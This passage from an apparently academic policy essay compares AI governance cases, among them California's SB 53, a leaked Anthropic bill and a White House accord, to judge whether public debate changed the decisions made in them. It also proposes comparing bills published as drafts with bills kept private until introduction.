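| California's SB 53 | Yes, on the experts' draft report and the bill | Author and governor cited the experts | Disclosure and incident reports added; audits dropped | The author had proposed most of it in 2024; industry opposed the bill | Modest for the experts' report, none for public comments |
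| Anthropic's leaked bill | Only after the leak | A public, point-by-point reply | Promise to reword preemption | Earlier company policy | Strong for the promise, weak for any change of policy |
| White House Accord | None on the text | None before signature | Voluntary commitments | Agreement among executives and officials | None for the text |

Only the leaked bill supports a fairly confident claim that public debate changed a decision, and that change is the smallest in the table. The partial return of fundamental rights to the EU code has the next strongest evidence. The influence on SB 53 came from a group that the governor had appointed rather than from a public.

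In the two more convincing cases, critics could read a draft before it was final and compare it with a commitment its sponsors had already made. That commitment was the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in one case and Anthropic's published framework in the other. The critics did not have to persuade anyone to accept a new principle. This is immanent critique in the sense explained earlier, and it seems to work even on people whom Habermas might have suspected of cynicism. Those who commented on the Action Plan had neither a draft nor a commitment of this kind to cite, and people outside the White House saw the accord too late.

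Five cases chosen for their prominence cannot prove that drafts and prior commitments explain when public debate changes decisions. The cases also leave out arguments that influence people slowly. If a LessWrong post from 2015 persuaded a student who now writes a company's safety framework, comparing drafts would not reveal that effect. Interviews with the people who wrote these texts could reveal some of this influence, though they may prefer to credit an argument rather than a lobbyist. A more reliable check would be to compare bills that sponsors published as drafts with bills they kept private until introduction. If the published drafts changed more often in ways that critics without private access had requested, publication would be a likely cause.
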